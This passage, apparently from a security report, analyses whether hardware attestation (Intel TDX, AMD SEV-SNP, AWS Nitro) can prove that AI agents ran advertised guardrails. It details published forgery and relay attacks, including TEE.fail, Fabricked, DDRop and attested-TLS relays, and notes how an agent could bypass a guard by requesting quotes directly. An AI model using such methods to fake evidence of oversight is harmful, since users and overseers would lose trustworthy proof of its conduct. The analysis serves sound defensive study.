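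Some organisations openly rely on trust in their cloud providers. Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, reviewed a timing attack on Intel TDX that requires full control of the host and a modified hypervisor. Its *T-time attack analysis* (2025) concluded that the attack did not directly affect Flashbots' products, because Flashbots trusts its cloud providers not to act maliciously at that level. This position is coherent, but it assumes more trust than Intel asks for, since TDX is supposed to make trust in the hypervisor unnecessary. Attestation may still help outsiders check which software Flashbots runs, but this reasoning puts the cloud provider back in the trusted computing base.

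### What Intel and AMD promise

Chip makers state fairly precisely which attackers they exclude. AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP (2020) treats AMD's own processor and firmware and the protected virtual machine as trusted, and the hypervisor, start-up firmware, device drivers and all other virtual machines as malicious and possibly working together. AMD had designed earlier versions for a narrower threat, a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious.

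AMD made a much narrower promise about physical attacks. According to the 2020 paper, SEV-SNP can block a cold-boot attack, in which someone analyses the memory chips offline. AMD excluded attacks on the memory bus, which connects the processor to memory, while the virtual machine is running. Its reason was that they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources".

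Researchers tested these limits in 2025 with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and its memory. Intel responded to two such attacks on SGX, its older technology for protecting parts of a program, by citing a 2021 scope statement. Intel said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and doesn't stop them from altering or replaying data. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. In October, a third attack, TEE.fail, reached newer machines, and Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

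AMD took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which announced no fix for an interposer attack called Battering RAM. Four weeks later, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix for TEE.fail. Arm also considers physical attacks out of scope, according to The Hacker News (2025). Both AMD notices cite the list of threats in the 2020 paper, but TEE.fail doesn't fit that list exactly. The physical attacks listed there are offline analysis of memory and active corruption of memory in a running machine. TEE.fail passively reads the memory of a running machine, so a customer who had studied the list in 2020 could reasonably have been unsure whether AMD promised to prevent it.

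Calling an attack "out of scope" limits what a manufacturer promises, but the manufacturer may still respond to it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates, released in December 2025, against a different physical attack that might let someone run their own code on the secure processor that signs AMD's reports. AMD released these fixes even though it called the attack outside its threat model. Intel updated its certificate revocation lists after the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key.

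The attester is also vulnerable to some attackers whom manufacturers include in their threat models. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes how a malicious cloud host can forge AMD's attestation reports by changing the motherboard's firmware, which AMD already treats as untrusted.

### The case against

Many customers buy these chips because they don't want to trust the company that runs the server. In *SEV-SNP*, a set of AMD slides, Singh recommends the technology for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted". Singh promises protection only against "offline" physical attacks, but a customer could easily assume the recommendation covers a host who opens the machine.

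In Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), HD Moore, who has worked in security for more than thirty years, is surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access from their threat models "when it's the entire point". Wombatech also counted more than a dozen organisations that gave users confusing, misleading or false assurances about what their TEEs protect. Some deployments add their own defences. Meta told Wombatech that WhatsApp's deployment would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, though it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's hardware.

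Forough and colleagues' argument against software-only guards also counts against their own exclusion. They reject these guards because anyone who controls a lower layer, such as the hypervisor, can bypass them. But an operator with physical access controls a layer below even the hypervisor. If the risk of interference from below is a reason to move from software to hardware, it is also a reason to doubt the hardware when the suspected party has physical possession of it.

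AMD's original reason for the exclusion has also weakened. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports an attack that needs brief access to the server and an interposer that costs less than $200 to build. The attacker must also control the server's software, which an operator already does. The research behind such attacks is still difficult, but an operator who can copy published designs doesn't have to repeat it.

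The most serious problem is that users often cannot tell whether the premise holds in their case. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues) points out that attestation doesn't show who hosts the machine. A user who doesn't know whether it is in a guarded data centre or somebody's office cannot estimate the physical risk, so P(C) in the inequality above is unknown. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. This is good advice, but users can't follow it from a quote alone. Intel adds that owners can identify which platform certificates they hold, but this helps only if the owner cooperates and the user has some reason to trust the owner.

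### A distrusted developer at a large cloud

Suppose a user wants financial advice from an agent whose developer is a stranger, and the developer runs the agent and its guard in a Nitro Enclave. The developer controls the agent but has no access to AWS's servers or hypervisor, so to fake an attestation they would need to find a flaw in AWS's isolation or get help from someone at AWS. Because AWS is separate from the developer and has different interests, trusting it as the attester is reasonable for most everyday purposes. The user can also check that AWS is the attester, because the certificates in the attestation document lead to Amazon's root certificate.

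The remaining risk comes from people with access to the provider's equipment. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says an attacker could reach a server's motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace. A user with a powerful enemy should take this risk seriously, but someone who wants to know whether a chatbot ran its safety filter probably doesn't need to.

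The choice of hardware changes what a dishonest provider could do. With Nitro, AWS controls both the measuring and the signing, so it could vouch for any software without physically tampering with the hardware. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor measures and signs, so the provider would have to attack the processor physically or exploit a flaw in it to do the same.

This separation of interests disappears when the cloud provider also supplies the agent. Bodea and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell agent services. A user who doubts that Amazon's agent runs its advertised guard would learn little from a statement signed by Amazon.

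### An agent on the distrusted party's own machine

Now suppose the same developer buys a server with a TDX processor and runs the agent at home. The developer controls the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, and can open the case with no security staff to intervene. Intel does not promise protection if the developer attacks the memory bus. Anyone who trusts the attester is therefore trusting the developer not to use this access.

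P(C) then depends on whether the suspected party decides to attack, so it can't be treated as a background rate of hardware compromise. That party will compare the cost and difficulty of the attack with the value of a false attestation. Rezabek and colleagues mention blockchain applications in which TEEs could protect millions of dollars, and the price of a $200 circuit board would not deter an attacker with that much to gain. The developer of a free chatbot may not think the attack is worth a weekend of work.

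An attestation from such a machine can still catch mistakes. Jin and colleagues want to catch negligent developers as well as malicious ones, and a negligent developer who installs the wrong version of the guard does not tamper with the memory bus, so the measurement will expose the error. Assuming an honest attester is therefore justified for mistakes, even on the developer's own hardware, but not for deliberate fraud, at least when the fraud would be profitable.

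A user cannot tell from an ordinary TDX quote whether a developer is renting from a large cloud, as claimed, or running the agent at home, because the quote would verify either way. Some designs tie the evidence to a particular data centre. Without that, a cautious user who receives an Intel or AMD quote from a stranger has to assume that the stranger owns the machine.

In ATI, the calling organisation can cheat even more easily, because its own host produces the report about its agent. It can change the reporting software directly, without an interposer. Nguyen and Husain suggest that hardware attestation could strengthen this step. That would make a false report harder to produce, but the organisation whose honesty is in question would still hold the chip.

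## Can an attacker forge a hardware attestation?

Researchers have forged attestations on current Intel and AMD servers, and the forgeries pass the checks that verifiers normally make. In symbols, a quote over a measurement M and report data D is

q = Sign(sk, M, D)

where sk is the secret attestation key. An attacker can either steal sk and sign any M and D, or leave sk in place and falsify the hardware's record of M before requesting a quote.

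TEE.fail, published in October 2025, steals a key from an Intel processor. Fabricked and DDRop, both from 2026, falsify the measurement on AMD and Intel processors respectively. TEE.fail and DDRop require physical access to a server, while Fabricked requires only control of the server's software.

### TEE.fail

A TEE's data has to leave the processor for the memory chips, and the processor encrypts it on the way. On current Intel and AMD servers, this encryption is deterministic. If K is the encryption key inside the processor, the ciphertext of data p at address a is

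c = E(K, a, p)

Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, because nothing on the right-hand side changes between those writes. Someone who watches the memory bus can't decrypt c but can recognise it when it reappears. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending TEEs against physical attacks, calls this deterministic encryption a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, the earlier interposer attack on older memory.

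Recognising repeats is enough to steal a signing key. To make a signature, a program picks a secret number k and uses it in a long calculation on an elliptic curve. To save time, the program cuts k into short pieces and looks up a ready-made result for each piece in a table. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *Poster: TEE.fail*, describe how they compiled a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table's entries and then watched which entries the program used. Each lookup gave away one piece of k. The rest is algebra. In the standard elliptic-curve scheme, the private key d, the hash z of the signed message and the signature (r, s) satisfy

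s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

where n is a public constant. The signature contains r and s, and the attacker knows z, so only the secrecy of k protects d. A single signing operation was therefore enough to recover the key.

The researchers attached an interposer to a server with a 5th-generation Intel Xeon processor and used their control of its operating system to route the relevant data through the interposer. An attacker therefore needs both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the cost of monitoring a memory bus at about $170,000. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

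The stolen key was the server's provisioning key, so Chuang and colleagues could certify attestation keys they generated themselves. With those keys, they could sign SGX or TDX quotes containing anything, on any processor and without a TEE.

The server was also fully patched. Intel rated it UpToDate, the highest level, so a verifier that checks only the certificates and the patch level would find nothing wrong. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one forged quote verified at that level even though its measurements were nonsensical. A relying party that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected this quote. But a real attacker would copy the approved measurement, which anyone can calculate in a design such as Proof-of-Guardrail.

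Intel's certificates cover any genuine platform, so an attacker can steal the key from a server they bought and use it to sign a quote. Physical security at a cloud provider's data centre doesn't protect users from this attack.

Intel lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel and AMD regard the attack as out of scope, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption.

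#### What the researchers did with the forged quotes

BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain inside TDX machines and handles millions of dollars each month. Its users rely on TDX to keep the machines' operators honest. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could, without being noticed, extract configuration secrets and front-run users, which means trading ahead of their pending transactions for profit. They tested this on a non-production instance, so nobody lost money.

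They also attacked dstack, a software kit from Phala Network that lets developers run existing applications in TDX machines with few changes. Forged quotes undermine every application that relies on dstack for its TDX guarantees. The researchers demonstrated this on two of them, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks (documents that contain runnable code) and a front end for a language model.

Applications like these can also use an Nvidia graphics processor that protects its own memory and produces its own attestation. The user then has evidence about two chips and assumes that both are in the same machine. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. Both applications passed Nvidia's check while their workloads ran with no TEE protection. Because the attestation was genuine, the researchers did not need to steal Nvidia's key.

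This worked because software on the main processor usually connects the chips. In Omega, for example, the hash that links the two attestations is only as trustworthy as the software that put it into AMD's report. Genuine evidence from the other chip can't make up for a false attestation from the main processor. A user of the language-model front end would see every check succeed while the operator could read the prompts and change the answers.

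Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have stopped the attack. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX, shares one master key among all its validators, the computers that maintain the chain. The researchers could have used a forged quote to join as a validator. Instead, they read a validator's private key directly from its enclave, which gave them the master key.

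On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, as it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the memory bus from an interposer. The stolen keys belonged to the application and did not include AMD's own attestation key, so they could not be used to forge an AMD report. The attack still matters for designs such as TRACE, where a gateway signs its records with a key that should never leave the TEE. An attacker who extracted that key the same way could sign false records without forging any hardware evidence.

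### Fabricked

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde forged AMD attestation reports without physical access to the server. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the boot firmware (the motherboard maker's software that starts the machine), both of which AMD already treats as hostile.

The attack targets the moment when SEV-SNP switches on. SEV-SNP's protection depends on the reverse map table, which is stored in main memory and records the security settings of every memory page. The hardware checks this table on each access and blocks the hypervisor from changing pages that belong to a confidential virtual machine. When SEV-SNP starts, AMD's security processor, which also signs the attestation reports, fills the table with safe values, including the entries that protect the table itself.

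Those values travel to memory over the Infinity Fabric, AMD's network for connecting processor cores, memory and devices. The security processor appears to set the routes to memory, which the boot firmware cannot alter. The boot firmware sets the routes to devices, because the motherboard maker knows what is attached to the board. It should then tell the security processor to lock the settings. Schlüter and colleagues found two flaws that work together:

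- The security processor never checked that the settings were locked.
- The fabric applied the device routes to the security processor's writes before it considered the memory routes.

Malicious firmware could therefore leave the settings open, and the hypervisor could divert the security processor's writes to a location with no device, where the fabric discarded them. The table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there, but the security processor reported that SEV-SNP had started correctly.

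Once the hypervisor controls the reverse map table, forging a report is fairly simple, and the forgery worked every time it was tried. The security processor computes a machine's launch measurement once and stores it on an encrypted page, which the table normally stops the hypervisor from writing to. With that protection gone, the hypervisor can start the approved image, save the encrypted measurement, start an altered image and replace the new measurement with the saved one. The security processor accepts the old value because the encryption key stays the same until the host restarts. When the altered machine requests a report, the security processor signs one that contains the approved measurement.

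The researchers also used the flaw to switch on debug mode, in which the security processor decrypts a machine's memory for the hypervisor. The hypervisor can't read the encrypted debug setting, so it overwrites the setting with arbitrary ciphertext until the right bit decrypts to 1. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, so it should take two attempts on average. In 1,006 experiments the average was 1.97, and the whole attack took an average of 1.59 milliseconds. The host does this after the machine has attested, so the attestation is accurate about the launch even though the host can read the machine's memory afterwards.

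All these tests used the AMD EPYC 9135, a processor from the Zen 5 generation. The researchers had no suitable motherboard for older generations and chose not to risk damaging a cloud provider's machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the flaw to a missing firmware check, rates its severity 5.9 out of 10 and lists fixes. AMD says the flaw affects some Zen 5 products, but Tom's Hardware found firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 in the same notice. AMD's score counts a serious effect on integrity and none on confidentiality, which is hard to understand because the debug attack lets the host decrypt a customer's memory.

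Fabricked is one of several attacks on this start-up phase. The earlier *RMPocalypse* corrupted the same table while SEV-SNP was starting and bypassed attestation with the same 100% success rate. The later *Mior* (2026) diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the protections are never properly set up, and the host can again forge valid reports. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (Khandelwal) notes that Mior also needs control of the hypervisor and boot firmware. Fixing one of these flaws is therefore weak evidence that the start-up phase is now secure.

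It is also hard to tell whether Intel's processors have a similar weakness. Intel likewise treats the boot firmware as untrusted, but Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test its memory routing because Intel doesn't document it. They note that a review of TDX by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, found no such weakness, but the reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code.

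The agent system Omega assumes that AMD's reports stay true even under a hostile hypervisor. Fabricked undermines that assumption. On a vulnerable server, an attacker who controls both the hypervisor and the boot firmware can make the reports false without touching the hardware.

### DDRop

DDRop also makes writes disappear, but it uses a circuit board on the memory bus. It exploits the lack of freshness, the guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it.

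Suppose that an address a holds the ciphertext c₁ of an old value p₁, and the processor tries to replace it with c₂. If the write never arrives, the next read returns c₁. The processor then computes

D(K, a, c₁) = p₁

where D is decryption. The result is valid data, written by the right party under the right key, and the processor can't tell that it is out of date. To notice the missing write, the processor would need to keep track of something that changes each time, such as a counter v, and use it in the encryption:

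c = E(K, a, v, p)

Decrypting c₁ with the new counter would then fail to produce the old data.

Intel's original SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, varied the encryption with every write. The server designs dropped this, along with protection against replayed data, as Intel raised the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. So the repeated ciphertexts that TEE.fail relies on and the stale data that DDRop relies on both result from making TEEs large enough for cloud workloads. *TEE Anchor* argues that waiting for robust hardware fixes isn't realistic as of 2026, partly because Intel discontinued the desktop version for performance reasons.

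In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops chosen memory writes without the processor receiving an error. The parts cost $159 per set when built in batches of ten, excluding development and assembly. An attacker must visit the server once to install the board, which takes minutes, and must control the hypervisor and boot firmware. The rest of the attack runs in software. Unlike the interposer for TEE.fail, this one works at the memory's full speed, so it causes no slowdown that the owner could notice.

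#### How a lost write becomes a false measurement

A page table maps a program's addresses to physical memory. In TDX, trusted firmware called the TDX module keeps the page tables of each protected machine encrypted, so that the hypervisor can't redirect the machine's memory. When the module adds a page to such a table, it overwrites the page's previous contents with empty entries.

If the interposer drops those writes, the old contents stay in place and decrypt to page-table entries that the attacker chose. The processor accepts these entries as if the module had written them, so the attacker's virtual machine can reach any address in physical memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

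The attacker uses that access on the rogue machine. The TDX module stores each machine's launch measurement in a control structure encrypted with that machine's key. Because the attacker is working from inside the same machine, the processor applies the same key, and the attacker can write a new measurement in plaintext. The rogue machine might contain a backdoor, but its measurement now matches that of a legitimate workload. When the machine requests a report, the module returns a valid one containing the false measurement.

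TDX offers an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, which detects data written under another machine's key. This mode prevents an attacker from tampering with other customers' machines, but it doesn't prevent the forgery, because the forgery uses only the attacker's own key. In the default mode, the attacker can also switch a victim's machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt as in Fabricked. The host can then copy the victim's memory and restore the original settings, and the victim's attestation never changes.

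According to The Hacker News, the researchers believe DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Intel and AMD place this attack outside their threat models too. No simple software patch is possible, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

#### Why the effect on AMD is smaller

DDRop also lets an attacker feed stale data to SEV-SNP machines, but the researchers report forged attestations only for TDX. SC Media describes the impact on AMD as "more limited" and gives no reason. The reason is probably that the two designs protect a machine's memory layout differently. Intel gives its own firmware control of the page tables, so an attacker who corrupts one gains control that the hypervisor normally lacks. On AMD, the hypervisor already manages the page tables, and the reverse map table checks whether each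 access is allowed. Corrupting a page table there would therefore give a malicious hypervisor little that it doesn't already have.

This offers AMD's customers little reassurance. SEV-SNP also lacks freshness, and Fabricked shows what can happen when certain writes to the reverse map table are lost. The smaller impact reflects what researchers have demonstrated so far, and future attackers may find a better target.

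### What a stolen key adds

A relying party can't distinguish a quote signed with a stolen key from one with a falsified measurement. A nonce exposes neither, because the attacker can get a signature over any nonce. Putting a public key in the report data doesn't help either, because the attacker's software supplies its own key and the user ends up with an encrypted channel to that software.

An attacker who falsifies measurements needs control of a vulnerable machine for every new report, so the forgeries stop when the owner repairs the machine or the attacker loses access to it. Other parts of the report, such as the firmware version, may still be accurate. If that version shows whether the owner has installed AMD's fix, a strict verifier could reject servers that are still vulnerable to Fabricked.

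A thief who has the attestation key no longer needs the machine. They can sign quotes on a laptop, invent every field the key signs, answer many verifiers at once, or sell copies of the key. Repairing the original server doesn't disable those copies, which work until verifiers reject the key's certificate.

AMD tried to limit this damage by tying the signing key to the firmware version. Each processor contains a secret root seed, S₂₅₅. Slightly simplified, the processor derives the seed for each lower version by hashing:

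Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ)

Firmware with version number v gets a key derived from the seed Sᵥ. It can compute the seeds of older versions, but it would have to reverse the hash function to get those of newer ones. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to pass it off as new.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this scheme on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, by extracting the root seed. They used a flaw in the start-up code to run their own program on the security processor with outdated firmware. AMD had prevented such a program from reading the seed but not from writing to the fuses that store it, and the researchers could work out the original bits by observing whether a write changed the resulting key. With the root seed, an attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, even one that AMD hasn't released,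 so a verifier can't stop this attacker by requiring the newest firmware.

The attack needs no physical access, so an attacker can steal keys without opening the case. However, it has only been shown on Milan, and newer processors make an additional check that blocks the first step. AMD acknowledged the flaw in the start-up code and published a security notice.

An attacker who obtained a manufacturer's root keys might be able to forge an attestation without attacking a processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the processors they ship, and that a government could secretly compel them to hand keys over. The author calls this speculative.

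### Which attacks a remote intruder could mount

The table compares the three main attacks with the theft of AMD's root seed.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers forged | Tested on | Cost or success rate | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and the operating system | Any SGX or TDX quote, using a stolen key | 5th-generation Intel Xeon | Under $1,000 | Out of scope |
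| DDRop | One brief visit, the hypervisor and boot firmware | TDX report with another workload's measurement | Intel TDX with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | Out of scope |
| Fabricked | The hypervisor and boot firmware | SEV-SNP report with another image's measurement | AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Worked every time | Firmware updates |
| Root seed theft | The host's software and boot firmware | Any SEV-SNP report, using a stolen seed | AMD EPYC 7413 (Milan) | Software only | Notice about the start-up flaw |

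A remote intruder could not carry out TEE.fail or DDRop alone, because somebody has to install the interposer. At a large cloud provider, that person would have to get past guards and biometric locks and work on a live server without being questioned. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls such attacks "loud" because several people would probably know about them. Besides dishonest staff, De Meulemeester and colleagues point to a quieter route, a memory module altered before delivery.

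Physical access also matters less after the initial hardware work. Once a DDRop board is in place, an accomplice can run the attack from elsewhere. Anyone who obtains a copy of a key stolen through TEE.fail can use it, even if they have never been near a server.

Fabricked and the root seed theft can be carried out remotely, but they require taking over the host completely and replacing its boot firmware. Shen and Qin did this through the server's management controller, which administrators use to maintain machines remotely. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. This could stop an intruder, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that it would do little against a cloud provider that designs its own boards. Another customer on the same server, or an agent confined to its own virtual machine, lacks this access and couldn't mount any of the four attacks without first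 escaping to the host.

A developer who rents a virtual machine is in the same position as that other customer. Even renting a whole physical server may not help, because cloud providers restrict changes to the firmware. But a dishonest developer could buy one suitable Intel server, extract its key at home and use that key to vouch for an agent running anywhere, with or without a guard.

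## How can a genuine attestation lead to a false conclusion?

A dishonest developer can sometimes mislead users without forging a quote. Even if the processor signs an accurate measurement with a key that has never left it, the quote shows only that a certain program started in some TEE. Users usually also assume that their messages reach that program, that no other code can interfere with it, that it still behaves as it did at launch, and that somebody checked the quote properly. An attacker can make any of these assumptions false without compromising the attestation key.

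### Evidence from one machine, a connection to another

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, starts each connection with a handshake. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server picks a secret number y and sends gʸ. Both then derive their encryption keys from the shared secret gˣʸ, which they can compute but an eavesdropper cannot. The server also signs the handshake with its certificate's private key, so the client can verify whose server it has reached.

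Attested TLS adds a quote, so the client also learns what software the server is running. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described RA-TLS, a widely copied design that carries the evidence in the server's certificate. The paper already warned of relay attacks.

To prevent relay, designers bind the evidence to the connection, which means putting a value into the report data that ties the quote to the machine at the other end. RA-TLS uses the server's public key. The client reasons that only the TEE holds the matching private key, so only the TEE can have signed the handshake. If an attacker obtains a copy of that private key, the reasoning fails. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe the attack:

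1. The attacker redirects the client's connection to an ordinary computer.
2. If the client sent a nonce, the attacker passes it to the genuine machine, which returns a fresh quote over the nonce and the public key.
3. The attacker picks a secret a, sends gᵃ to the client, signs the handshake with the copied key and attaches the quote. Every check passes.
4. The client and the attacker now share gˣᵃ. The attacker reads the client's request, forwards it to the genuine service over a second connection and returns the real answer.

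The client receives the right answer, so nothing seems wrong. The quote accurately describes the genuine machine, but no evidence links that machine to the secret used to encrypt the client's messages.

#### Seven ways to bind a quote

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a formal analysis of this problem using ProVerif, a tool similar to Tamarin. His team examined designs in which the server sends its quote during the handshake, and tried seven values for the report data. The table combines the values listed in Sardar's slides (2026) with the users named in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

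| Value in the report data | Named users |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta, in an earlier version |
| A separate attestation nonce | None |
| The early exporter | None |
| The server's public key | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's updated version and an industry consortium's project |
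| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF proposal |

The early exporter is a value that TLS can produce before the two sides have agreed on their shared secret. If the report data contains only a nonce, the attacker can simply forward it. Including a public key makes the attack harder because the attacker also needs the private key. But none of the seven values depends on the shared secret, gˣʸ, and the researchers found relay attacks against all of them.

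They also doubt that any quote sent during the handshake can be bound to the keys that encrypt the application's data. TLS derives those keys from the handshake messages, which include the quote, and a quote can't contain a value computed from itself. They therefore recommend attesting just after the handshake, when the report data can include a value derived from the finished connection. In a relay, the genuine machine's quote would contain a value from its connection with the attacker, and the client would detect that this doesn't match the value from its own connection.

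*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that the IETF has not endorsed. The underlying paper passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a security conference, and its ProVerif models are public, but the draft is less careful in places. It argues that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing because the flaw's severity score of 7.5 is higher than those of hardware attacks such as Fabricked. However, TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD put it out of scope, so the scores are a poor guide to which attack is worse. The draft also lists Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as a supporter, but the statement it quotes is about digital sovereignty and doesn't mention relay.

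#### What the press reports got right

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarised a report from The Register in July 2026. According to the article, none of seven binding methods prevented relay, and the flaw (CVE-2026-33697) affects WhatsApp's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Meta uses Private Processing to run AI features such as message summaries inside TEEs, and Contrast runs containers (packaged applications) in confidential virtual machines.

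The draft supports the claim about the seven methods and names both products as vulnerable. But CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* describes a flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of a third system, Cocos AI. According to that entry, the attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS private key, a condition SC Media left out. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 assessment that recorded no known exploitation.

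On 29 July, Edgeless published an advisory confirming the problem in Contrast. Sardar and colleagues list no advisory from Meta and still considered Private Processing vulnerable in September. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper the company has since updated, describes report data that covers a nonce from the client and a hash of the server's public key. This closely matches the sixth method in the table, so the finding should apply to WhatsApp if an attacker can get the private key.

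A relay attack on WhatsApp's Private Processing would be hard because the protected machine generates a new key pair for every connection request, so an attacker would have to obtain each key while the client was connecting. Someone able to read keys from the machine's memory could probably read the messages there too, and wouldn't need a relay. Sardar and colleagues' best answer is that keys can also leak without anyone reading memory, for example if the machine generates predictable ones. AMD disclosed that some Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success. The researchers say this doesn't show that any attested TLS product was affected. The risk to WhatsApp users is therefore real, but its size hasn't been measured.

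#### How developers responded

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledged the limitation and set out a plan to fix it. Oina and Miladinovic's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* then announced a design that binds evidence to the keys that encrypt the handshake, which is "Level 2" in Sardar's scheme. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated 9.1. One concerned evidence tied to the wrong session, so the binding was evidently hard to get right. In September, Privasys, another developer, archived the vulnerable code in two of its libraries and moved them to attestation after the handshake.

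Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one protocol construction, "not the hardware, and not remote attestation itself". Anjuna has an interest in this reading because it sells confidential computing software and says its own architecture already reflects the fix. The reading is still correct for the relay attack, which works with an accurate quote from an intact processor.

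#### When a relay does harm

Gu and colleagues set out what a relay requires. Let T be the ability to pass the client's check of the server's identity, and B possession of the secret that the quote endorses. An attacker with an ordinary computer then needs both:

T ∧ B ⟹ successful relay

In many designs, one private key both authenticates the server and ties the connection to the attested machine, so an attacker who steals it can impersonate that machine. TLSLatch separates these two functions. Its attestation quote shows that gʸ, the server's key-exchange value for the current connection, came from the protected machine, and the client's side holds back outgoing data until it has verified this. A stolen certificate key is no longer enough, because the attacker's key-exchange value, gᵃ, came from somewhere else.

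A second route remains. Let R be access to a live protected machine that the client's policy accepts. If the attacker can also recover the client's request through that machine, then

T ∧ R ⟹ successful relay

Binding doesn't help here, because the connection does involve a machine with acceptable evidence. An attacker might meet this condition by using a physical attack to read the memory of a server they own.

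The harm depends on what the user concludes from the quote. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the quote covers a hash of the instruction and the reply. If the developer forwards the instruction to another machine that runs the same guard, the user is still right to conclude that the reply passed through the guard. But a firm that sends staff records to an agent platform concludes that only the protected machine can read them, which is false if the records pass through a relay that can read them too. Omega puts a nonce and a hash of a new public key into the report data, so its confidentiality depends on the matching private key staying secret.

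An attacker can also relay in the opposite direction. *PRA-TLS* (2026) considers a client application that must attest to a service. A compromised client can forward the service's challenge to a healthy machine and return that machine's evidence. An agent that must prove its state before a tool releases data could do the same. The Nvidia attestation that Chuang and colleagues borrowed from another computer was also evidence about the wrong machine.

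### Code outside the measurement

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the attestation does not measure the developer's agent, and a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run commands inside the enclave. Unless the wrapper prevented it, the agent could then request a quote directly from the TEE for a reply that the guard never checked. The quote would contain the right measurement and a matching hash, so the user could not tell that the guard had been bypassed.

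As a solution, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only "non-executable prompt artifacts", which are text such as instructions, not programs. All the code in the enclave would then be measured and open to anyone's inspection. This is sensible, but text can still steer a model that calls tools. If one of the measured tools runs commands inside the enclave, a malicious developer may need only a prompt that tells the agent to use it. The restriction therefore works only if the wrapper also prevents its tools from accessing the guard and the attestation interface. Jin and colleagues likewise say that developers must fix all vulnerabilities in the measured program.

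The restriction also burdens honest developers who have written private tools. They would have to publish the tools as part of the wrapper or run them outside the enclave, where the measurement doesn't cover them.

Auditors found a similar gap in WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity. In one, the system loaded configuration files after the measurement. These files set environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to programs. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library when a program starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have passed verification.

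The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have supplied tables that described a fake device and gave it access to protected memory.

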